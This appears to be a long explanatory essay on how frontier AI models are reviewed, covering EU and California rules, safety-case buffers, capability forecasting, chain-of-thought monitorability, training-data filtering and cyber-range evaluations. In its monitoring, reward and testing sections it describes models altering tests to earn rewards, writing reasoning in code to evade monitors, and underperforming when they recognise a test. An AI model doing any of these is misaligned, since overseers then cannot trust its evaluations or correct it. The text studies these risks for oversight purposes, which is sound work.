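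Companies release new versions so often that fully reviewing each one would take a great deal of effort, much of it spent on models that add no danger. The safety chapter of the European Code of Practice therefore contains a shortcut. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes it as one of the clauses that keep the Code focused on frontier models.

The developer compares its new model with a "safe reference model" one risk at a time, so a model could qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. An earlier model can serve as the reference only if it has gone through the full assessment and the AI Office has the report, or if it was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025. The developer must also know the reference well. The Code presumes that it does if the developer made the reference itself. If another company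 made it, the Code presumes this only when the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to pass three tests.

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- On relevant light-weight benchmarks, all the new model's scores are lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
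- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

The developer itself decides whether the model passes, and it does not need the AI Office's approval first. It must justify the decision in its report to the Office, which normally receives it by the time the model goes on sale. Samwald and colleagues, however, require a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors and missing information.

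When a model passes, the developer still has to identify risks, run the benchmarks and write the report. The requirements it can skip mostly involve outside scrutiny, namely testing by independent evaluators before release, free access for them afterwards, and publication of a summary of the report. These are also the checks most likely to catch a developer's mistaken belief that nothing important has changed.

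Light-weight benchmarks are a weak basis for such a belief. If the old and new models both answer almost every question correctly, equal scores are little evidence of which is more dangerous. The third test is supposed to catch what the benchmarks miss, but it covers only known differences, and a developer that searches less thoroughly will find fewer of them.

Small changes could also add up under this rule. Suppose a reference model completes 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark and the developer treats a difference of one percentage point as negligible. If the developer compares each new version with the previous one, the tenth new version could complete 50% of the tasks without failing any comparison. If the developer always compares with the original, no version can exceed 41% without failing. Reviewers who see only the latest change can miss the cumulative change, as the FAA did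 with the 737 MAX.

It is not entirely clear from the wording whether such a chain is allowed. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that passed by comparison may have skipped parts of it. On a strict reading, that model can't be the next reference, but on a looser one it can, because it did everything the Code required. The strict reading is better for safety, and the AI Office could settle the matter by stating that every comparison must go back to a model that outsiders have tested. Even then, a chain could start from a model that was on sale before July 2025 and never went through the assessment.

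If a reference model loses its status, for example because someone discovers a serious danger in it, the developer has six months to find another reference for the newer model or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. The newer model can stay on the market in the meantime unless the developer concludes that its risks are unacceptable, and it may already have a successor by the time the six months end.

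### California's "substantially modified" models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses a simpler trigger. It requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

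The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must describe in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they do not have to explain how they decide. Each year, a state department must review the law's definitions of who it covers and may recommend updates, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

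Both schemes leave the decision to the developer. A European signatory has to work through the three tests and defend the result to a regulator, whereas a Californian developer can choose its own criteria as long as it publishes them. Those criteria could be stricter than the European ones or much looser, but because they are public, outsiders can compare them between companies and complain when a developer ignores its own. California's law also prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about how they are following their frameworks.

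This law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a modified version that stays inside the company does not trigger a transparency report. Large developers must instead send the state a summary of their assessments of internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

### Buffers and expiry dates

A review would be of little use if every better prompt invalidated it. The illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues therefore includes a buffer for expected improvements. The developer measures what the model can do now, forecasts how much better it could become, and argues that the improved version would still be below the danger limit. The forecast covers a year of better scaffolds and prompting, as well as additional training that uses 10% of pre-training compute, or 10<sup>25</sup> of the 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations that pre-training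 takes in the example.

The buffer for extra training probably ends at 10% of pre-training compute, though the sketch is loosely worded. It lists training that uses "over 10%" as part of the buffer, which would leave the buffer without an upper limit, yet the developer must prepare a new safety case once the buffers have been surpassed.

On that reading, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning would have stayed well inside a 10% allowance, even though it more than quadrupled the model's mathematics score, because it took only about 4% of the processor time of pre-training. The year has a similar weakness, because a single clever scaffold could deliver in a month all the progress that the developer expects in a year. A developer would do better to state the buffer as a gain on particular tests, and to repeat those tests with the best public scaffolds every few weeks.

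There are reasons to reopen a review even when the model has not changed. Buhl and colleagues suggest updating a safety case at regular intervals or after events such as the discovery of a new jailbreak, which is a way to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. If the case assumes that the model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should track the actual share after release. The triggers in the European chapter include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, new uses, serious incidents and near misses. They also include better testing methods, since these may show that the original tests missed something.

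A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the model's earlier justification must finish the new assessment before releasing the change in Europe. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, except for models that have not changed, will have a more capable successor within a month, or qualify as similarly safe for every risk. Anthropic's own policy includes a comparable commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

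### Six changes to Model M

Suppose reviewers finish their review of Model M in January. With all filters off, the model completed 18 of 50 simulated attacks on computer networks. The reviewers set the danger limit at 30 and allowed for a gain of 8 over the following year, which would bring the model to 26. Over the year, six changes go into the log.

1. In February the developer rewrites the chat app's default instructions to get shorter answers. The review stands, because the attack tests did not use those instructions. The developer reruns the tests of the app's ordinary behaviour, since shorter answers might leave out warnings.

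2. In March the developer stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. The hash no longer matches, so the review does not automatically cover the new file. The developer repeats the attack tests and the refusal tests and gets the same results. The reviewers extend their findings to the new version and record both hashes.

3. In May the coding agent gets a scaffold that lets several copies of the model divide up a task. Model M now completes 23 attacks. The review stands, but the gain has used up 5 of the 8 in the buffer. The new figure also applies to the downloadable weights, because anyone who has them could build a similar scaffold.

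4. In July the company that sells the triage tool fine-tunes the model on 6,000 patient records. The finding on network attacks very probably survives, since the records contain nothing about networks. The findings on honesty and refusals lapse for this version, because fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change behaviour elsewhere. The review carried an application condition for this case: the company must repeat those tests before any hospital uses the new version.

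5. In September the developer offers security firms a version of the chat app without the hacking filter. The finding on abilities stands, because the testers had already switched the filters off. The conclusion that filters would block misuse does not apply to the new product, which needs its own argument based on how the developer vets and monitors the firms. The public app is unaffected.

6. In November the developer wants to let the coding agent use ten times as much computing power per task. In trials Model M completes 28 attacks. Compared with the May version the gain is 5, which looks acceptable against a buffer of 8. Compared with the version that the reviewers tested in January, it is 10. The review lapses even though 28 is below the limit, because the forecast behind it was wrong and there is little room for another surprise. The developer can hold back the new setting until a fresh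 review is complete. It can do nothing about the downloaded copies, whose owners can raise the computing power whenever they like, so the reviewers should have set a much larger buffer for those in January.

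## What can be judged before a model is trained

Suppose the developer of Model M shows a reviewer its plan before training starts. The network will have a trillion parameters and will learn from 20 trillion tokens of text. The reviewer can use these two numbers to estimate how much computing power pre-training will take and how well the model will predict text, but they are much less useful for predicting what the model will be able to do. The plan also contains design choices that affect how safely people can use the model later, some of which are very hard to reverse once training has begun.

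### Computing power and loss

Engineers estimate the computing power for pre-training with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Model M's pre-training would therefore take 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If a network sends each token through only a few of its experts, as V4-Pro does, N includes only the parameters used for each token.

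The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is its loss. To calculate it, engineers take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the result over a large body of text. A lower loss is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results, known as a scaling law:

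L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

- L is the predicted loss at the end of pre-training.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict human text perfectly.
- A/N<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. A and α are constants that the researchers estimate from their experiments.
- B/D<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss from having limited data, with B and β estimated in the same way.

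The 2022 constants, often named after the team's model Chinchilla, are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For Model M, they give a loss of 1.69 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 1.80. A model with this loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 17%.

The constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data for 240 of the training runs from a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and that rounding the constants had made the predictions worse. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which give Model M a loss of 1.88. The correction changes the predicted loss by 0.08. That is more than the gap between Model M and an infinitely large model with unlimited data, which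 is only 0.06 under the corrected formula.

Both versions are also extrapolations, since the largest models in the experiments had about 16 billion parameters, roughly a sixtieth of Model M's. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined how far such extrapolations can be trusted. For four published sets of training runs, they searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure had chosen. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. The resulting estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. This was partly because the standard procedure had missed the best fit, but even nearly perfect fits can diverge widely. They offer a method for calculating the range of plausible forecasts, and a reviewer would do well to ask for that range.

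### Why loss is a poor guide to hacking ability

Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, the reviewer could not answer the main question. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, very little of which concerns security flaws. Under the corrected formula, a model with a tenth of Model M's parameters and a tenth of its data would need a hundredth of the computing power and have a loss of 1.96. It would typically give the correct token a probability of 14%, compared with 15% for Model M. Nobody could tell from those figures whether either model would find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

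The pre-training loss also leaves out the effects of later training, which can be large, as DeepSeek's mathematics results showed. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes a method that turns public records of real software flaws into training exercises. Training on these exercises raised the success rate of Qwen 3.5, an existing Chinese model, by 28.5 percentage points to 58.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark based on real flaws.

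Ordinary skills can be hard to predict too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18. On the others, scores got worse as loss fell, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or followed no clear trend. Small changes in method also mattered. On a common-sense quiz, one set of experiments produced a clean curve, while another, with fewer answer choices and other differences, produced a curve that changed direction. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may solve some of these problems, and several groups have since tried.

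### Forecasting particular abilities

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs to forecast new ones. The network predicted a model's accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of a run, using the model's scores from the first 20% along with the probabilities the model assigned to individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the standard method, even though the standard method was given the true future loss. The standard method's error was about four times as large on models with unfamiliar data, sizes and architectures as on familiar ones. This is a serious weakness for a design review, because reviewers most need a forecast when the architecture is new.

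Another approach measures how well a model follows a solution it did not write. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still identify the right next step when given the previous ones. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, recorded how models scored each token in solutions written by stronger models. Rankings of 18 models based on these scores had a correlation of 0.81 with their true order on hard reasoning tests, compared with 0.36 for rankings by ordinary loss.

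Patel and colleagues then used early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to forecast the final scores of a 7-billion-parameter model after 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computing power. On one science quiz, though, the method missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from computing power was almost exact. The forecasts covered only one model on multiple-choice tests, and did not include tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

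A reviewer who has only the plan can't use either forecast, since both need a partly trained model, but small experiments are possible earlier. Patel and colleagues also trained tiny models on 25 candidate collections of text. For more than 85% of the pairs of collections, they correctly predicted which would work better for a model with a billion parameters, using about a hundred-thousandth of that model's computing power. Small models can also reveal an ability before it would normally appear. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. A reviewer could ask a developer to run this kind of experiment with hacking tasks, though four times the computing power is only a modest increase in scale.

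*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) presents a method for predicting when a model will suddenly gain an ability. The method raised no false alarms in 18 training runs set up so that the ability could never appear. This is encouraging, but with only 18 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15%. Such forecasts probably also can't be made perfectly accurate, because benchmark scores vary from one checkpoint to the next. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found evidence of this in predictions of a 13-billion-parameter model's results on 30 tasks, based on smaller models.

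Agent capabilities are closer to what worries reviewers. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting the scores of leading models and checked them against 38 existing models. The best method based on computing power had a typical error of 10.5 percentage points. The best method based only on release date was more accurate, with an error of 8.2 points, probably because the date also reflects improvements in training methods. For January 2026, the paper forecasts that agents would complete 54% of the tasks on a software engineering benchmark with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best public ones. The 33-point difference comes from tools and effort outside the model's architecture and training recipe.

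Reinforcement learning adds uncertainty, since developers now use it heavily after pre-training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied it using chess, where they could check every move. They pre-trained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, then rewarded them for solving puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, pre-training loss predicted final performance well, and a small mathematics experiment showed the same pattern. On hard puzzles, however, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made before, and it reinforced some incorrect ones. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, made accurate predictions over a hundredfold increase in computing power, but only in two video games. They write that reinforcement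 learning in general still lacks a guiding principle for predictable scaling.

Forecasters can predict scores on familiar tests to within a few points if they have similar models or early checkpoints to work from. But none of this research shows that anyone could have predicted how much better Mythos Preview would be than Claude Opus 4.6 at attacking Firefox.

### Whether the model reasons in readable text

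Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read this text for warning signs, such as a plan to tamper with a test. The architecture largely determines how much of a model's reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought.

In a standard language model, each token passes through the layers once, and the last layer's output can return to the first only as a written token. Reasoning that needs more steps than the layers allow therefore has to go through text. In a design with latent reasoning, the network instead feeds its internal state back into itself without turning it into words. Developers have a practical reason to try this, because an internal state can carry far more information than a single token. A reviewer can tell from the architecture whether a design has such a loop, so this is one of the few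 safety questions that can be answered from a plan.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that readable reasoning gives overseers a new but fragile opportunity to monitor models, and that developers should consider how their design decisions affect it. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers report on five conditions that monitoring depends on. The first is that the model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex problems. A move to latent reasoning breaks this condition, even if the other four are met.

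Latent reasoning, which happens in a model's internal states rather than in text, may still be partly open to monitoring. Researchers can train a second program to translate those states into text, or look for patterns in them that accompany dishonesty. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared latent-reasoning models with models that reason in text on mathematics and question answering, and found that whether latent reasoning was harder to monitor depended on the task and the monitoring method. These were ordinary problems, so the same tools may not catch a model that is planning something harmful.

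A model's written reasoning may not be faithful, meaning that it may not accurately represent how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might follow a hint in the user's question but write out a derivation that never mentions the hint. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that monitoring can work without complete faithfulness. If a harmful task is so hard that the model cannot do it without writing down intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in the text. Testers can check whether a task is that hard by having the model attempt it without written reasoning. If the model fails, hidden reasoning on easy and harmless tasks does not matter much.

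This argument still holds only if a monitor can understand the text, and a model might learn to write in a kind of code. Training can make that more likely if a grader penalises suspicious passages in the reasoning, because it then strengthens whatever avoids the penalty, including misbehaviour that the model no longer writes about. The argument also gets weaker as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. Before training, a reviewer can confirm that the design keeps reasoning in text and that no grader penalises that reasoning, but only tests on the finished model can show how informative the text is.

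### What the training data leave out

A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data before a model learns it. Removing the knowledge after training is much harder, because by then it is spread across billions of weights.

The best evidence comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text on biology topics that could help with weapons and pre-trained models on the rest. The models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, but their general abilities were unaffected. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens meant to restore the knowledge. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), undoing this kind of filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing safeguards that developers add after pre-training. The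 paper also describes an experiment on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the excluded subject more in larger models. If that holds at much greater scale, filtering would be especially valuable for models like Model M, whose weights anyone can download and train further.

Some developers already exclude potentially dangerous material from training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developer of another model excluded malware, collections of attack code and practical hacking instructions, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

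Filtering is probably less effective against hacking than against biological weapons. Making a weapon from a pathogen takes specialised facts that a model can't easily work out for itself, whereas Mythos Preview's hacking skill grew out of general ability in coding and reasoning. No developer would remove all computer code from the training data. A reviewer can read the filtering rules and check a sample of what they removed and missed. But a filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone pastes into a prompt or that a search tool retrieves, so the reviewer's finding should cover only what the model knows without outside help.

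### What the training rewards

The recipe also shows which behaviour the developer intends to reinforce. Suppose Model M's coding agent will earn a reward whenever a program passes its tests. A reviewer can point out that the agent could also earn the reward by altering the tests, and ask the developer to put them where the agent cannot change them. This is easier to fix before training than afterwards, when the developer would have to find the habit and train it away.

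It is much harder to predict how rewards and examples will affect the model's general conduct. Reading the dataset is not enough, as the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o showed. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict whether a trained model will misbehave, given the training data, the model and the situation. Leading language models were not good at this on their own, so the researchers built a system that splits the question into parts. They suggest that auditors could use such forecasts to examine a developer's training plans. For now, a forecast could help an auditor decide which data to question, but it would be a weak basis for approving the data.

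### How the developer will protect the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the model without its filters, monitoring or access rules. Security therefore has to be in place by the time training produces weights worth stealing. Inspectors can directly test a data centre's locks, networks and staff checks before training begins, when the model's abilities do not yet exist.

RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five security levels for protecting model weights from theft. A developer at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, and the fourth and fifth levels are meant for state-backed attackers. No company met the third level in September 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Even a developer that intends to publish its weights, as Model M's does, needs security during training, because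 after a theft it could no longer decide to withhold them in light of the test results.

### Notification and risk assessment

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes that governments gradually introduce checks that apply before a model is trained. Developers would first have to notify the government of any planned training run above a threshold of computing power. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, possibly as a safety case for the training run itself. The assessment would cover the abilities and risks they expect, their information security and their plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment on it. Eventually, developers might also need a regulator's approval.

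Governments were then using a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so Model M, at 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, would be just above it. Belfield accepts that computing power is only a proxy. Regulating models by their abilities would be more direct, but a developer knows the computing power before training, and the threshold exempts almost everyone else. Belfield also argues that the burden would be small because only a few companies carry out such large training runs, once or twice a year, and they already plan them carefully. However, leading developers now update their models more often than that. Belfield also explicitly assumes that progress will keep coming mainly from more computing power. If better training methods let a developer reach the same abilities with far fewer operations, dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

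### Whether review before release comes too late

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, argues in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that testing before release is necessary but insufficient. A dangerous model already exists inside the company by the time anyone tests it, and thieves could steal it or staff could release it by accident. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model, for example, leaked to the public. Dangerous abilities may also appear only after release, or after someone fine-tunes the model or gives it new tools. An advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, and future models might keep learning after their evaluation. CFG wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development.

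CFG's strongest argument is that theft or internal use of a model could cause harm before a release review begins. Anthropic's experience with the internal use of Mythos Preview supports this. IST notes that the long tasks on connected systems that most worried the company were hard to test in advance. CFG's other points show that release tests can miss dangers, but a reviewer with only a plan would know even less about how a model behaves after release or whether it can recognise a test.

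The main objection is that too little is known before training to justify a refusal. In the test, Model M completes 18 of 50 simulated attacks, and the danger limit is 30. A forecast of this score that was off by about 8 percentage points, as in the best method of Pimpale and colleagues, would be wrong by four attacks, which might be tolerable. But a gap of 33 points between simple and excellent scaffolds would amount to 16 or 17 attacks, more than the 12 that separate Model M's score from the limit. A regulator that relied on such forecasts would block some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones, and a developer could reasonably complain that the decision was arbitrary. No developer could honestly provide the guarantees that CFG wants for a new frontier model, so requiring them would in effect ban such models.

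The objection is much weaker against a refusal based on facts a reviewer can check. A regulator doesn't need to predict Model M's hacking ability to find that its developer can't keep out ordinary criminals, has no plan for testing, or has chosen latent reasoning with no way to monitor it. The regulator could ask the developer to correct these faults first.

Regulators could also make the decision in steps. In *AI Regulation*, Avin sets out a flow chart for regulating advanced models in which the developer of a high-risk model first trains a small version and gives it to outside evaluators. The developer then trains larger versions, submitting checkpoints along the way, and stops if unexpected dangers appear. The evaluators would have something to test at every stage, and could use the forecasting methods that need a partly trained model. The plan depends on dangers showing up gradually.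 Avin acknowledges that it does not cover a model that starts to deceive its evaluators between one step and the next without earlier warning.

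## Testing what a trained model can do

Once a developer has trained Model M, reviewers can experiment on it and rely much less on forecasts. Its abilities are the easiest thing to judge without reference to a particular deployment, because its usual conduct depends more on its instructions, its users and the work it is doing. Reviewers look for a ceiling, which is the most the model can achieve with good tools, plenty of computing power and no filters. That ceiling should also hold in a hospital's triage tool, where the model has fewer tools and more restrictions. Reviewers need to see a great many failures before they can say that the model lacks an ability, since a single success would show that it has it.

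### From a harm to a test score

Testers usually work through six steps. Hacking is a useful example, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results for several models.

1. Choose a harm. "An attacker takes over a company's network and steals its research" is specific enough to test, while "cyber risk" is not.
2. Work out which abilities the harm requires. This attacker has to find security flaws, steal passwords, move from one computer to the next and keep a plan going for many hours. If the testers overlook an easier route to the same harm, good results in the later steps will be misleading.
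3. Build proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that need the same abilities. AISI has 95 short ones at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The harder tasks include attacking cryptography and unpacking disguised malware. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% at the top level. Short tasks can't show whether a model can combine its skills, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to conquer, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.
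4. Obtain a version with reduced safeguards, which normally only the developer can supply. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking. Testers who used the public version would mostly be measuring refusals.
5. Elicit hard. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. It can include better prompts, tools and scaffolds, repeated attempts, a larger budget of tokens and even further training.
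6. Compare the results with a threshold that someone set before seeing them. Model M's reviewers chose 30 successes in 50 simulated attacks. OpenAI's own framework has a "critical" level for cybersecurity, and the company places both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra there, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which it had spent five months building with the American security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The corporate, management and research areas each have their own system of accounts. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a route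 to the target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route either, according to Diario TI.

The models began on a computer with access to the network but no login for it. They had to recover a scrambled copy of the password for the research area's main administrator account, which would give them control of the Windows computers there. AISI gave them no guidance beyond this goal.

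| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short another GPT-6 Astra run, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its earlier ranges. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. That prediction was wrong, even though the people who made it had designed the network and knew its defences in detail.

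AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" in a post quoted by The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human partner could have improved them. But several conditions made the task easier than a real attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). No security team was watching the network. AISI had turned off one of Windows' password protections because it worked poorly in the simulation. The computers also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers without first breaking into the outer ones.

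The floor therefore applies to what the models can do once they are inside a small, unwatched network. The test is much weaker evidence of whether they could have got in from outside, and AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

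Evidence from real software supports the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used programs and mobile devices.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the tested versions ran without their cyber safeguards, so the scores do not represent what an ordinary customer would get. This limits what the test shows about OpenAI's products, but it helps in a general review, which has to measure what the weights can do without any safeguards.

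### What a clean result proves

Suppose that testers make 60 independent attempts to get a model to do something harmful, and all of them fail. If the model's true chance of success in each attempt is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians summarise such a result with a 95% upper limit, the value of p at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

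For 60 attempts the limit is about 4.9%. The result is good evidence that the model succeeds less than one time in ten, but it doesn't rule out a success rate of one in 25.

Sixty runs would usually miss rarer successes. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% would have no successes in 60 runs, and so pass the test, 94% of the time, because 0.999<sup>60</sup> is 0.94. If people then made 10,000 real attempts, about ten would succeed. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, testers would need 2,995 runs without a success. At the median time and cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, that many runs would cost about $500,000 and take 46,000 hours, although many could run at once. A large developer could afford this for one task, but hardly for every task and every new version.

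How reassuring a low success rate is depends on the harm. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't. With a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Someone trying to make a pathogen might spend weeks in a laboratory on each attempt and have trouble telling whether it had worked, so the same rate would be far more reassuring.

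The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Sixty attempts may consist of 20 runs on each of three tasks, all with the same scaffold. If the scaffold can't open a type of file that every solution requires, all 60 runs will fail for the same reason, and the testers will learn little more than they would from one run. Testers usually learn more from a wider range of tasks and tools than from extra repetitions.

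Small samples are a problem even without such faults. If a model failed all twelve attempts at Zero Energy, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. Twelve successes would show that the model can do the task, and would also suggest that it is reliable, since the corresponding lower limit is 78%.

### How a supposed ceiling breaks

The upper limit applies only to the model as the testers used it. More effort can raise the success rate itself, sometimes from zero to nearly 100%.

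AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens on each of its short hacking tasks so that it can compare them over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this cap and a simple scaffold understate what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt once the cap was removed. A review based only on the capped runs would have reported a limit on the model's ability that was caused by the test settings. The typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so the same cap would have stopped it after about 3% of those tokens.

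*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two ranges with different amounts of computing power. Performance rose log-linearly with no plateau, which means that each tenfold increase in computing power added roughly the same amount. If Model M completed 10 steps of a range with a million tokens and 16 with ten million, this pattern would predict 22 with a hundred million. Reviewers can therefore check a model's score by testing it again with ten times the budget. If the score stops rising, the model may be close to its ceiling, but if it is still rising, the budget is still limiting the result.

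Scaffolds can have a similar effect. The one that helped Gemini 3 Pro so much with visual puzzles came from a company that had no part in training the model. A developer can't test scaffolds that nobody has invented yet, but it can measure how much its own best scaffold improves performance, give outside teams time to build a better one, and allow for further gains.

A model's ceiling can also change while the developer is still working on it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be chance. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before. The product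 name had not changed, so anyone relying on the April result would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

These gains all came from honest attempts to measure the model. A model that recognises a test might also underperform on purpose, and a bigger budget might not reveal this.

### The inability argument

An inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot cause a particular harm, depends on four premises.

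- The harm requires a certain ability.
- The model did not show that ability in tests.
- The tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it.
- Later tools, prompts and training will not give the model the ability while the review is in force.

If all four are true, the conclusion holds for the chat app, the coding agent, the triage tool and the downloaded weights alike.

Leading models plainly show the ability to do serious hacking and to give some kinds of help with biological weapons, so developers can no longer argue that these models are safe because they lack those abilities. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes results that AISI published in December 2025. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus when they used AI models as when they used only the internet.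 Models were also better than PhD-level experts at helping people fix experiments that had gone wrong.

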